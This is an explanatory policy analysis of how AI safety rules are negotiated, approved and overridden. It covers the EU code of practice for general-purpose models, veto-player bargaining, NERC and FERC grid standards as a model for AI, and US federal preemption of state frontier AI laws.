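The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk, which a few companies make. The table compares its final version with earlier texts on four points.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final chapter, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Third draft: outsiders assess the model's systemic risks before release, with exceptions | Outsiders test the model before release, with exceptions | Slightly looser |
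| Risks that every developer must assess | Second draft: five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | Looser than the second draft, stricter than the third |
| Incident reports | AI Act: "without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Clearer |
| Models similar to ones already assessed | Third draft: lighter duties for models considered safe enough | Lighter duties if the model meets set conditions | Clearer |

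The final chapter narrowed external evaluators' task from assessing a model's overall risks to testing the model. A developer can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The second exception could reward a developer for offering evaluators poor terms. After release, the developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model to look for problems.

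The duty is still substantial, and California's legislators removed a similar one from SB 53 in the same year. Developers resisted it, but someone from a non-profit who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that this resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft of the copyright chapter replaced a duty to check outside datasets for infringing material with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

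The list of risks is the clearest case of a change that companies had requested. The second draft required every developer to assess five risks. Google and Microsoft, in confidential papers with identical wording, asked the drafters to make assessing one of them, large-scale illegal discrimination, optional. The third draft did so. The four risks that remained mandatory were weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers had to consider other risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities, and developers largely judged for themselves whether a risk met those criteria.

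The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, although they may both have copied a trade association's text. It does not prove that their papers persuaded the drafters, who also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. But if thousands of employers use the same model to read job applications, one bias in it could affect more people than any single company's software.

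The final chapter kept the list of four risks but set stricter requirements for identifying others. Developers must follow a set procedure that covers, among other things, risks to fundamental rights, public health and society as a whole, but they still decide for themselves which of these risks their models pose.

The final chapter replaced a vague phrase about incident reports with specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Security breaches include the theft of model weights, so a developer would have to report a theft even if nobody had yet used the stolen model. New York's 72-hour deadline does not apply to theft alone.

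The exemption for similar models avoids unnecessary repeat assessments. For example, a developer might assess a large model and later release a smaller, cheaper version. The smaller model qualifies as similarly safe if it scores no higher on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, creates no new way for harm to occur, and has no known difference that would raise the risk. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation and write a shorter report.

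But the developer makes this comparison itself, and quick tests may miss a dangerous ability. The chapter also lets developers use a model released before July 2025 as the safe point of comparison, although no such model went through the code's full assessment. This allowance matters less each year, because few new frontier models are weaker than those of early 2025.

A general principle in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) makes it stricter over time. Developers will often have to use "at least the state of the art" in assessing and reducing risks, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule a risk out. A test that was good enough in 2025 may therefore not be good enough in 2027. But the state of the art depends heavily on the developers' own practice, so if they all stopped improving their tests, the requirement would stop getting stricter.

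Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act pays relatively little attention to deliberate misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), while the code meant to explain the Act requires extensive precautions against such misuse. They also warn that the discretion left to providers could weaken the limits on agents.

The code's transparency chapter may be weaker than the Act. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models use, while the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines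 assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, a concession that contradicts the Act can stay in the code if the rest of the code is good enough.

### What signing does, and what refusing costs

A developer that signs the code can cite it when the AI Office asks how it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way would. However, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. This makes the code weaker protection than a harmonised standard, which gives developers who follow it a presumption of conformity.

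The code also creates no new legal duties. If a signatory abandons one of the code's measures, the Commission can fine it only if it shows that the company breached the Act. But the company would lose its simplest evidence that it complies with the Act.

A developer that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance in other ways. The Commission expects it to explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code, and has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine, which may reach 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

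### Who signed

The day after the code appeared, Meta, Google and OpenAI had still not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google and OpenAI signed within weeks. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
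| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the Commission's list | Meta, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

The number of full signatories had fallen from 28 in April 2026, after eight small organisations left and one, AI Studio Delta, joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures. They make little difference to safety, because every large developer that had signed remained a signatory.

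xAI's choice shows that a developer can take the code in parts. It must still comply with the Act on transparency and copyright, but it has to demonstrate this in its own way.

### Why the right to refuse gives developers power

The Commission needed the big developers to sign, because a code that only small companies followed would have explained the law only to firms whose models pose little systemic risk. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the big developers, and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get them to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had said before the third draft that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation.

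A developer can win more concessions with such a threat when refusing to sign would cost it less. Suppose a company that refuses would spend €15 million a year proving compliance in its own way and face a 10% chance each year of a €100 million fine. Refusing would then cost it €25 million a year on average, so it should sign any code that costs less than that to follow. If it thinks the chance of a fine is only 2%, it would expect refusing to cost €17 million a year, and the drafters would have to cut €8 million worth of demands from a €25 million code to keep its signature.

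The chance of a fine looked low in 2025. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and developers had until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Trump administration was also pressing the EU not to enforce its digital rules against American companies. These conditions gave the developers more bargaining power while the experts wrote the code.

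The developers' power still had limits. The Act's duties bind every provider that offers a model in the EU, so a company that rejects the code must still test its models and report incidents. It also gives up its influence over how signatories and the AI Office apply the code. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate. Developers could not be sure that their competitors would join them in refusing to sign, and Meta's refusal mainly drew attention to Meta once Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed.

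The outcome is consistent with a negotiation in which both sides had something to lose. The drafters made concessions on discrimination and copyright but kept outside evaluation and short reporting deadlines, and nearly all the leading American developers accepted the result. Meta's refusal also suggests that the drafters were unwilling to concede everything needed for every developer to sign.

### How the code has changed since 2025

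The code's text appears unchanged since July 2025. Its interpretation has continued to develop through the Signatory Taskforce, where the companies that signed the code discuss with the AI Office how to apply it.

The taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Some developers include these clauses in their safety frameworks. If a competitor has already released a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, the developer may argue that its own, equally dangerous model would add little to the total risk. If every company argued this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. The exemption for similar models is different because it compares a new model with a safe one.

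Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office said it would accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, but had not yet settled how to check that evidence. Some signatories may have hoped for a less strict reading. The reading could be loosened again at a later meeting, without a public draft or consultation.

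In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the code's rules about responsibility for risk within a company. It explains four roles that a developer must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking independently that the system works. It finds that assigning these roles needs the most clarification and adds a detailed checklist for doing so. The checklist makes a vague commitment easier to verify but does not amend it.

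Some critics want better checks more than new wording. In November 2026, three research and advocacy groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. That would make the exemption for similar models safer, because someone other than the developer could repeat the comparison.

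The code provides for a review at least every two years, so the first is due around the middle of 2027. The developers will then be negotiating with a Commission that can fine them, a power it lacked during the talks on the first version.

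## Who must approve a standard, and what happens if nobody acts

A standard usually needs approval from someone other than its drafter before it has legal effect. Legislators who require this approval have to decide who may refuse it, whether the approver may rewrite the text or only reject it, and what happens by default if the parties disagree or nobody acts. That default can matter more than the approver's opinion of the standard.

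### A bargaining model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal imagined a school board that proposes a budget to voters, who can only accept it or fall back on a sum fixed in advance. The worse this fallback is for voters, the larger the budget they will accept.

The same reasoning applies to a safety standard. Suppose its strictness can range from 0 (no rule) to 10. The drafter wants 10, while the approver wants 4 and prefers whichever outcome is closer to 4.

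| Default if the approver refuses | Its distance from 4 | Strictest standard the approver will accept |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (0) | 4 | 8 |
| A weak rule (2) | 2 | 6 |
| A strict rule (10) | 6 | 10 |

In the last row, the drafter does not have to concede anything, because a strict rule applies automatically if the approver refuses. In the middle row, a weak rule already in force makes a strict one harder to obtain, because the approver has less to lose by refusing. A weak statute may therefore protect people today but reduce what its supporters can win later.

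An approver who can also rewrite the text will change it to 4. That weakens the standard here, but the same power would strengthen a standard that an industry had drafted for itself. If the industry wants 3 and its supervisor wants 9, a supervisor who can only approve or reject will accept 3, because rejecting it leaves the standard at 0, while a supervisor who can rewrite the text will change it to 9.

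The model assumes that only one offer is made and that each side knows what the other wants. A real approver may reject a standard it finds acceptable because it hopes for a better offer later. The numbers therefore indicate the direction in which a default shifts the outcome, but not the outcome itself.

### How several approvals add up

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree, particularly if they want different things. If a standard needs five independent approvals and each is 90% likely, it has a 59% chance of getting all five. If each is 80% likely, that chance falls to 33%.

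Real approvals are rarely independent, because the same companies lobby at every step, one election can replace several approvers, and an official may find it easier to agree once others have. If all five approvers always decided alike, the chance of passing would stay at 90%.

Drafters also adjust their text before they submit it. If a drafter knows the approver will accept a strictness of at most 8, the drafter proposes 8 and the approver agrees. The standard is then weaker than the drafter wanted, even though nobody refused anything. With several approvers, the most reluctant one sets the limit. If the default is no rule, adding an approver who wants 3 lowers the strictest acceptable standard from 8 to 6, while adding one who wants 7 changes nothing.

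Drafters therefore soften standards in advance more often than approvers openly refuse them. An open refusal usually means that someone misjudged the approver or wanted a public fight. Counting refusals, such as governors' vetoes, will understate approvers' influence.

### The European Commission's check

The European Commission checks a harmonised standard before citing it in the Official Journal. It cannot rewrite the text, but the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation allows it to leave a defective clause out of the citation. In 2015, it cited a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded the clause on how well the driver can see from the cab, and manufacturers could still rely on the rest of the standard.

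A member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection, before or after the Commission cites the standard. The Commission must then decide whether to cite it in full, in part or not at all. The objector must argue that the standard falls short of what the law requires, so this procedure can remove a weak standard but offers little help to a government that finds one too strict.

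If the Commission refuses to cite a standard, the Act's duties still apply on the same dates, so companies have a reason to support a text that the Commission will accept. As with late standards, this incentive lasts only while companies believe those dates will not be postponed.

### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies fail to. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, neglected fundamental rights or delivered something that didn't match the request. The Official Journal must also contain no standard on the subject, and the Commission must not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

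The last condition protects the standards bodies from an impatient Commission, but a committee that keeps promising its draft for next year can easily argue that the period is still reasonable.

A committee of national officials also votes on the specification. If a qualified majority rejects it, the Commission cannot adopt the text as it stands. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can normally proceed. But if the measure protects people's health or safety, the Commission must first revise the text or take it to an appeal committee. A split among the member states can therefore delay the kind of rule that a safety law needs.

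Common specifications would be harder to ignore than harmonised standards. Following either gives a company a presumption of conformity, but a company that does not follow common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Common specifications lapse once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, so industry can replace the Commission's text by finishing its own standard.

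The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. The Act's preamble calls common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution" (European Union, 2024). MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering common specifications at that point. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* describes a plan to publish non-binding guidelines instead if the standards were still missing.

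Guidelines would help companies that want to comply, and the Commission could issue them quickly. But they give no presumption of conformity. A committee also has less reason to hurry if it expects a delay to lead only to guidelines than if it expects to lose control of the text.

The Act treats codes of practice differently. As adopted in 2024, it let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, after a vote in the same kind of committee. The Act does not specify exactly what general validity would add for a company that has not signed the code. For the code on general-purpose models, the Commission instead published an assessment in August 2025 that found the code adequate. This avoided a formal vote in which member states could have blocked the code, and it left the code voluntary.

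### White House review

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant agency rules for the White House. A February 2025 order extended this review to independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The office can return a rule with objections or suggest changes, which agencies usually accept. Its defenders argue that it notices costs and conflicts a single agency would miss, and that an elected president should be able to control what the government does.

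The office mostly influences rules by editing them. In *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011), Rena Steinzor, Michael Patoka and James Goodwin found that 76% of the rules it reviewed in the early Obama years were changed, compared with 64% under George W. Bush. It rarely returned a rule formally. All three worked with an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation. Their count includes minor edits, so it shows how often the office intervened but not how much it weakened the rules.

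Under the 1993 order on White House review, an agency may publish its rule once the time for review has run out. But the head of an agency rarely wants to defy the president, so the agency usually waits. In February 2011, the workplace safety agency submitted a proposal to limit silica dust, which causes a fatal lung disease. The review had a 90-day limit but took two and a half years, and nobody had to reject the proposal or publish an argument against it to cause that delay.

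### Congress's power to reject a rule

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can reject a finished rule but cannot amend it. Both houses must pass a resolution by simple majority, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. If the resolution succeeds, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new statute authorizes it, so one successful resolution can block rules on a subject for years.

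Presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules, so the Act matters most after a change of president. Congress used it to overturn only one rule before 2017, then 16 in 2017 and 2018. Rules that agencies issue late in a session get a fresh review period in the next one. If an agency finished a rule on testing frontier models in the autumn of 2028, a new Congress and president could cancel it early in 2029, and the agency could not simply reissue it.

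If Congress does nothing, a federal agency's rule stands. The REINS Act, a bill the House has passed several times, would reverse this default for major rules, which would lapse unless both houses approved them. Opponents could then block a major rule by keeping it off the agenda, even without a majority against it.

Congress once had a quicker way to cancel executive decisions. Many statutes let one house do it without the president's signature, and in 1975 the House of Representatives used such a clause to overturn the government's decision not to deport an immigrant named Jagdish Chadha. The Supreme Court struck the clause down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A future AI statute therefore cannot let one house, or a single committee, veto an agency's safety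 rules.

The Court soon applied the same principle to a veto by both houses. In 1982, after lobbying by car dealers, Congress had vetoed a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made dealers disclose known defects in used cars. The ruling freed the Commission to issue the rule, but the version it adopted in 1984 dropped that requirement, so the rule's opponents largely got what they wanted even though the veto was unlawful.

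### How the electricity industry votes on its own rules

American power companies take part in approving the standards that bind them. After a 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States, Congress decided in 2005 to make reliability standards mandatory. A private body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Google and several independent writers have proposed this arrangement as a model for AI.

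Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, no standard takes effect until FERC approves it. FERC may approve a standard that it finds just, reasonable and in the public interest, and must send back one that it disapproves. It may order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, but it may not write one itself. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition, where established companies might use safety as an excuse to keep out rivals.

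Before a standard reaches FERC, a pool of registered voters must approve it. At least 75% of the pool must respond, and at least two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour (NERC, 2008). The voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large electricity users and government bodies. According to NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), each segment has equal weight so that no single interest can defeat a standard.

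In one worked example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), the largest segment votes 200 to 40 for a standard, or 83% in favour. A segment with only ten votes has eight in favour, or 80%, and the two percentages count equally. The average across the eight segments that cast votes is just under 69%, so the standard narrowly passes, although 75% of individual voters supported it.

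Consumers have less weight in practice than this formula suggests. A segment gets full weight only if at least ten of its members vote, and NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) found that four of the ten segments had never reached it. The two segments for electricity users were chronically short of members. Total membership fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and some organisations told NERC that they could not keep up with the drafts and ballots.

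### A standard that the industry voted down

The history of PRC-029-1 shows what happens when voters reject a standard. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronic inverters. When a fault briefly disturbs the voltage, some of them disconnect, which can turn a small fault into a large loss of power. The standard requires them to stay connected, or "ride through" the disturbance.

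| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | FERC ordered NERC to write standards for these plants |
| 2–12 August 2024 | The standard failed a ballot with 53% in favour |
| August 2024 | NERC's board used an emergency power for the first time |
| 24 September–4 October 2024 | The standard passed a new ballot with 84% |
| 4 November 2024 | FERC's deadline for NERC to submit the standard |
| 24 July 2025 | FERC approved the standard |

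The August figure comes from the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024), and the October figure comes from its next count. The August ballot was not the first to fail. According to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024), voters had failed to agree in several ballots, and the November deadline was in doubt.

The board can use its emergency power, Section 321 of NERC's rules, when a ballot pool rejects a standard that the regulator, FERC, has ordered. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered* (2024) says the board may then take special action to complete the standard. NERC adopted this power because of an earlier dispute with FERC, which could not write a missing standard itself. In March 2010, FERC found that industry ballots could stop NERC from obeying its orders and told NERC to change its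 procedure to remove the conflict. NERC objected, but FERC (2010) upheld the decision that September, noting that the voting process had already kept NERC from fully carrying out an order on equipment ratings.

In the terms of the bargaining model, Section 321 changed the default outcome of a failed ballot from no new standard to one that the board might complete without the voters. The rise in support from 53% to 84% in two months fits this explanation, but the voters were also considering a revised draft, and some may have thought it better. FERC approved the resulting standard about 21 months after its original order (FERC, 2025). The first harmonised standard under the AI Act took nearly twice as long from request to citation.

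NERC's board had to use Section 321 again before the end of 2024, for a standard on cold weather, after leaving the power unused for more than a decade. NERC's task force took this as evidence that the ordinary procedure was failing on urgent risks. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that in February 2026 the board accepted plans for simpler ballots and a faster route for urgent standards.

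Orders from FERC can also produce quick results. In July 2026, it told NERC to address the risks that data centres and other large computing loads pose to the grid. By 21 October, NERC had proposed adding the owners and operators of these loads to its register of regulated companies, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). The proposal concerns who must follow reliability standards, which is usually easier to agree on than what the standards should require.

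### Copying the grid model for AI

Christopher Covino proposed the grid model for AI developers in CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, written after California weakened SB 1047. He thought Congress would never create a conventional AI regulator but might accept a body that used the industry's own expertise. He conceded that concerns about regulatory capture and lax standards would be valid, and he wanted strong federal oversight and a role for civil society.

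Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names NERC as one of several models for a "frontier AI regulatory organization". Frontier developers would be its members, and its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. Google describes such bodies as working under a government agency's supervision and "ultimate veto". It does not specify whether the agency could also order the body to write a rule, or write one itself.

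That omission matters because an industry body is most likely to fail by writing a weak rule or none at all. An agency can veto a weak rule, but then it has no rule. FERC can order a new draft, which helps somewhat, but Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FERC cannot impose consequences if the draft it receives is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can add to or delete from the rules of the private bodies it supervises, including FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers.

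Thomas would give an AI supervisor the power to request a rule by a set deadline and to issue its own if the industry body failed to respond adequately. Developers would then have a reason to write a serious rule first. He would also have the supervisor define "frontier developer", because incumbents could otherwise define the term to suit themselves.

Letting the approving agency rewrite standards also has a legal advantage. American courts do not let private bodies make binding rules without government approval, and some have suggested that approval alone is not enough. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against a private regulator of horse racing partly because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the regulator's rules. Congress gave the Commission that power within weeks. An AI statute that gave an agency only FERC's narrower powers might face a similar challenge.

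But a supervisor that can rewrite rules can also weaken them. Thomas notes that presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the politics of the day. He would require the supervisor to take public comments, give reasons for its changes and defend them in court. He would also give independent governors a two- or three-seat majority on the industry body's board.

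AI standards could also be easier to block because there are few frontier developers. A NERC ballot can involve hundreds of voters with different businesses. If six frontier developers voted under the same two-thirds rule, any three of them could block a standard. Adding segments for researchers, business customers and the public would reduce that risk, but only if those groups had the money and staff to keep voting. Electricity users have not managed to keep voting at NERC.

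No such body exists for AI yet. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for one in July 2026, and that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

### When an approval step improves a standard

FERC's handling of the cold-weather standard is a good example of how an approver can be useful. During a winter storm in February 2021, generators in Texas failed and much of the state lost power. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) describes deaths from hypothermia, house fires and carbon monoxide, and notes that public scrutiny of NERC faded along with the memory of the blackout. FERC kept working on the problem after that.

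In February 2024, NERC submitted a standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold. It let owners declare some protective measures infeasible under criteria such as "reasonable cost" and "good business practices". An owner could have used these criteria to excuse almost any omission, and an auditor would have struggled to prove the excuse invalid.

That June, FERC approved the standard and told NERC to correct it (*Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification*, 2024). FERC wanted the vague phrases replaced with "objective, unambiguous, and auditable terms". It also required owners to get NERC's approval before taking longer than the standard's maximum to fix their plants, and to tell other companies on the grid about their plants' limits in the meantime.

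FERC's decision made the standard better for several reasons. FERC did not share the power companies' interest in keeping costs down, and its staff understood what the wording would allow. It published its reasons, so anyone could check whether the next draft answered them. When a text is sent back, the old rules usually stay in force while the drafters argue, but FERC avoided this by approving the standard first. The revision still met resistance, and NERC's board had to use its emergency power to complete it.

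The review of the silica proposal had almost none of these features. The White House office could hold the text without publishing an objection, and workers had no new protection in the meantime. If a draft AI standard required only "appropriate" tests for dangerous capabilities, its approver could follow FERC's example by putting the draft into force, naming the missing tests, and setting a date after which the approver's own list would apply.

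## Overriding state rules: federal preemption and lawsuits

A state safety standard can become law and still never bind a developer. Congress can preempt it, meaning override it with a federal law, or a court can suspend it or strike it down. The states have written most of America's binding rules on AI safety, so developers who dislike those rules have good reason to seek preemption and to sue.

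### How federal law overrides state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In express preemption, a federal statute lists the kinds of state law it overrides. In implied preemption, the statute has no such list, but a court infers that Congress left no room for state rules on the subject or that the state and federal laws conflict. They conflict if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

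An express preemption clause can set a floor, which lets states demand more than the federal law, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. For example, New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and California's normally gives them 15 days. The table assumes that both states count the same events as incidents and that any federal reporting duty would allow seven days.

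| What Congress enacts | Deadline in New York | Deadline in California |
|---|---|---|
| A federal duty that sets a floor | 72 hours | 7 days |
| A federal duty that sets a ceiling | 7 days | 7 days |
| A federal duty with no preemption clause | Probably 72 hours | 7 days |
| A ban on state rules, with no federal duty | None | None |

The third row lists New York's deadline as only probable because a company could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours, but a judge might decide that Congress chose seven days to give companies time to investigate. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). An injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag, but the Court rejected her claim because the federal regulator had deliberately let car makers choose between several kinds of restraint. It did so even though the statute contained a savings clause, which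 preserves some state law. Similar clauses in AI bills may also preserve less state law than they appear to.

### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress first considered a ban on state AI rules that created no federal duty to replace them. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

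President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In November he demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off part of the federal broadband money for any state whose AI laws were "onerous". The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify those laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order singled out Colorado's law, claiming that it might force models "to produce false results" (quoted in Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*).

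An executive order can't cancel a state law, because the president has no general power to do so. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days. The order instead puts pressure on states, which risk a federal lawsuit and the loss of some money if they pass strict laws.

The Federal Trade Commission tried implied preemption. On 1 July 2026, it voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind judges, and since *Loper Bright* they decide for themselves what a federal statute means. The theory would be hard to apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't force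 a model to give false answers.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to limit state regulation of AI by statute. Its framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would have let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws.

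### Three years without state rules on development

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. Frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, and the largest would have needed outside audits. Section 121 would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The section would have preserved general laws, injury claims under state common law, and rules that apply when a company releases a model or afterwards. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

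It is hard to separate development from release in a frontier safety law. California requires developers to have a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and much of that assessment happens before release. A developer could argue that this requirement regulates development, and the state could answer that it regulates what the public learns about a product on sale. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the clause could preempt all three state frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. In a letter that Broadband Breakfast quotes, 203 state lawmakers predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

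"Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative whose own frontier bill died after the White House opposed it. If Congress had passed the draft at the start of 2027 and courts had applied it to Illinois, the state's yearly audits could not have begun until 2030, instead of 2028. The draft's section on outside verification would also have expired after three years, so if the government had needed two years to license the first verifiers, they would have had only one year to work.

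Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the draft for turning a state floor into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall.

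### A narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. In its summary, Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. California might still argue that obligations already in force are not "new".

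The July bill would have been stricter than California's law on incident reporting. Its normal deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and it counts unauthorised access to model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt. A federal ceiling can therefore raise the standard that applies in a state.

But federal preemption also prevents states from correcting Congress's mistakes. For instance, the bill requires no audit of a developer that spends billions before it has much revenue, and section 9 would have stopped every state from closing that loophole. The ban covers fewer subjects than the June draft did, but it could last much longer because the summary mentions no expiry date.

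### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers nearly the same areas of state law.

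Critics objected most to what Congress would offer in return. The journalist Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Bullock expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by selling the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also have made it harder for the government to block a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry".

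Anthropic conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal affairs team, wrote that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and should result in a national policy stronger than what the states can achieve separately. The new wording would make clearer that states can set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. If Anthropic makes that change, Illinois could keep rejecting unqualified auditors even if federal law let them register.

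Cimino also pointed out that federal law overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The comparison supports his critics' case more than his own, because federal agencies license every commercial nuclear plant and review high-risk devices before anyone can sell them, while Anthropic's draft would have let developers release models without anyone's approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the statement in his newsletter thezvi, replied that the draft fell short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition for preemption.

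### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country. It can't cheaply build a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Congress represents voters in every state. The federal government also has intelligence agencies, export controls and its own centre for testing models. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, a state attorney general would probably know less about it than federal officials and could do less in response.

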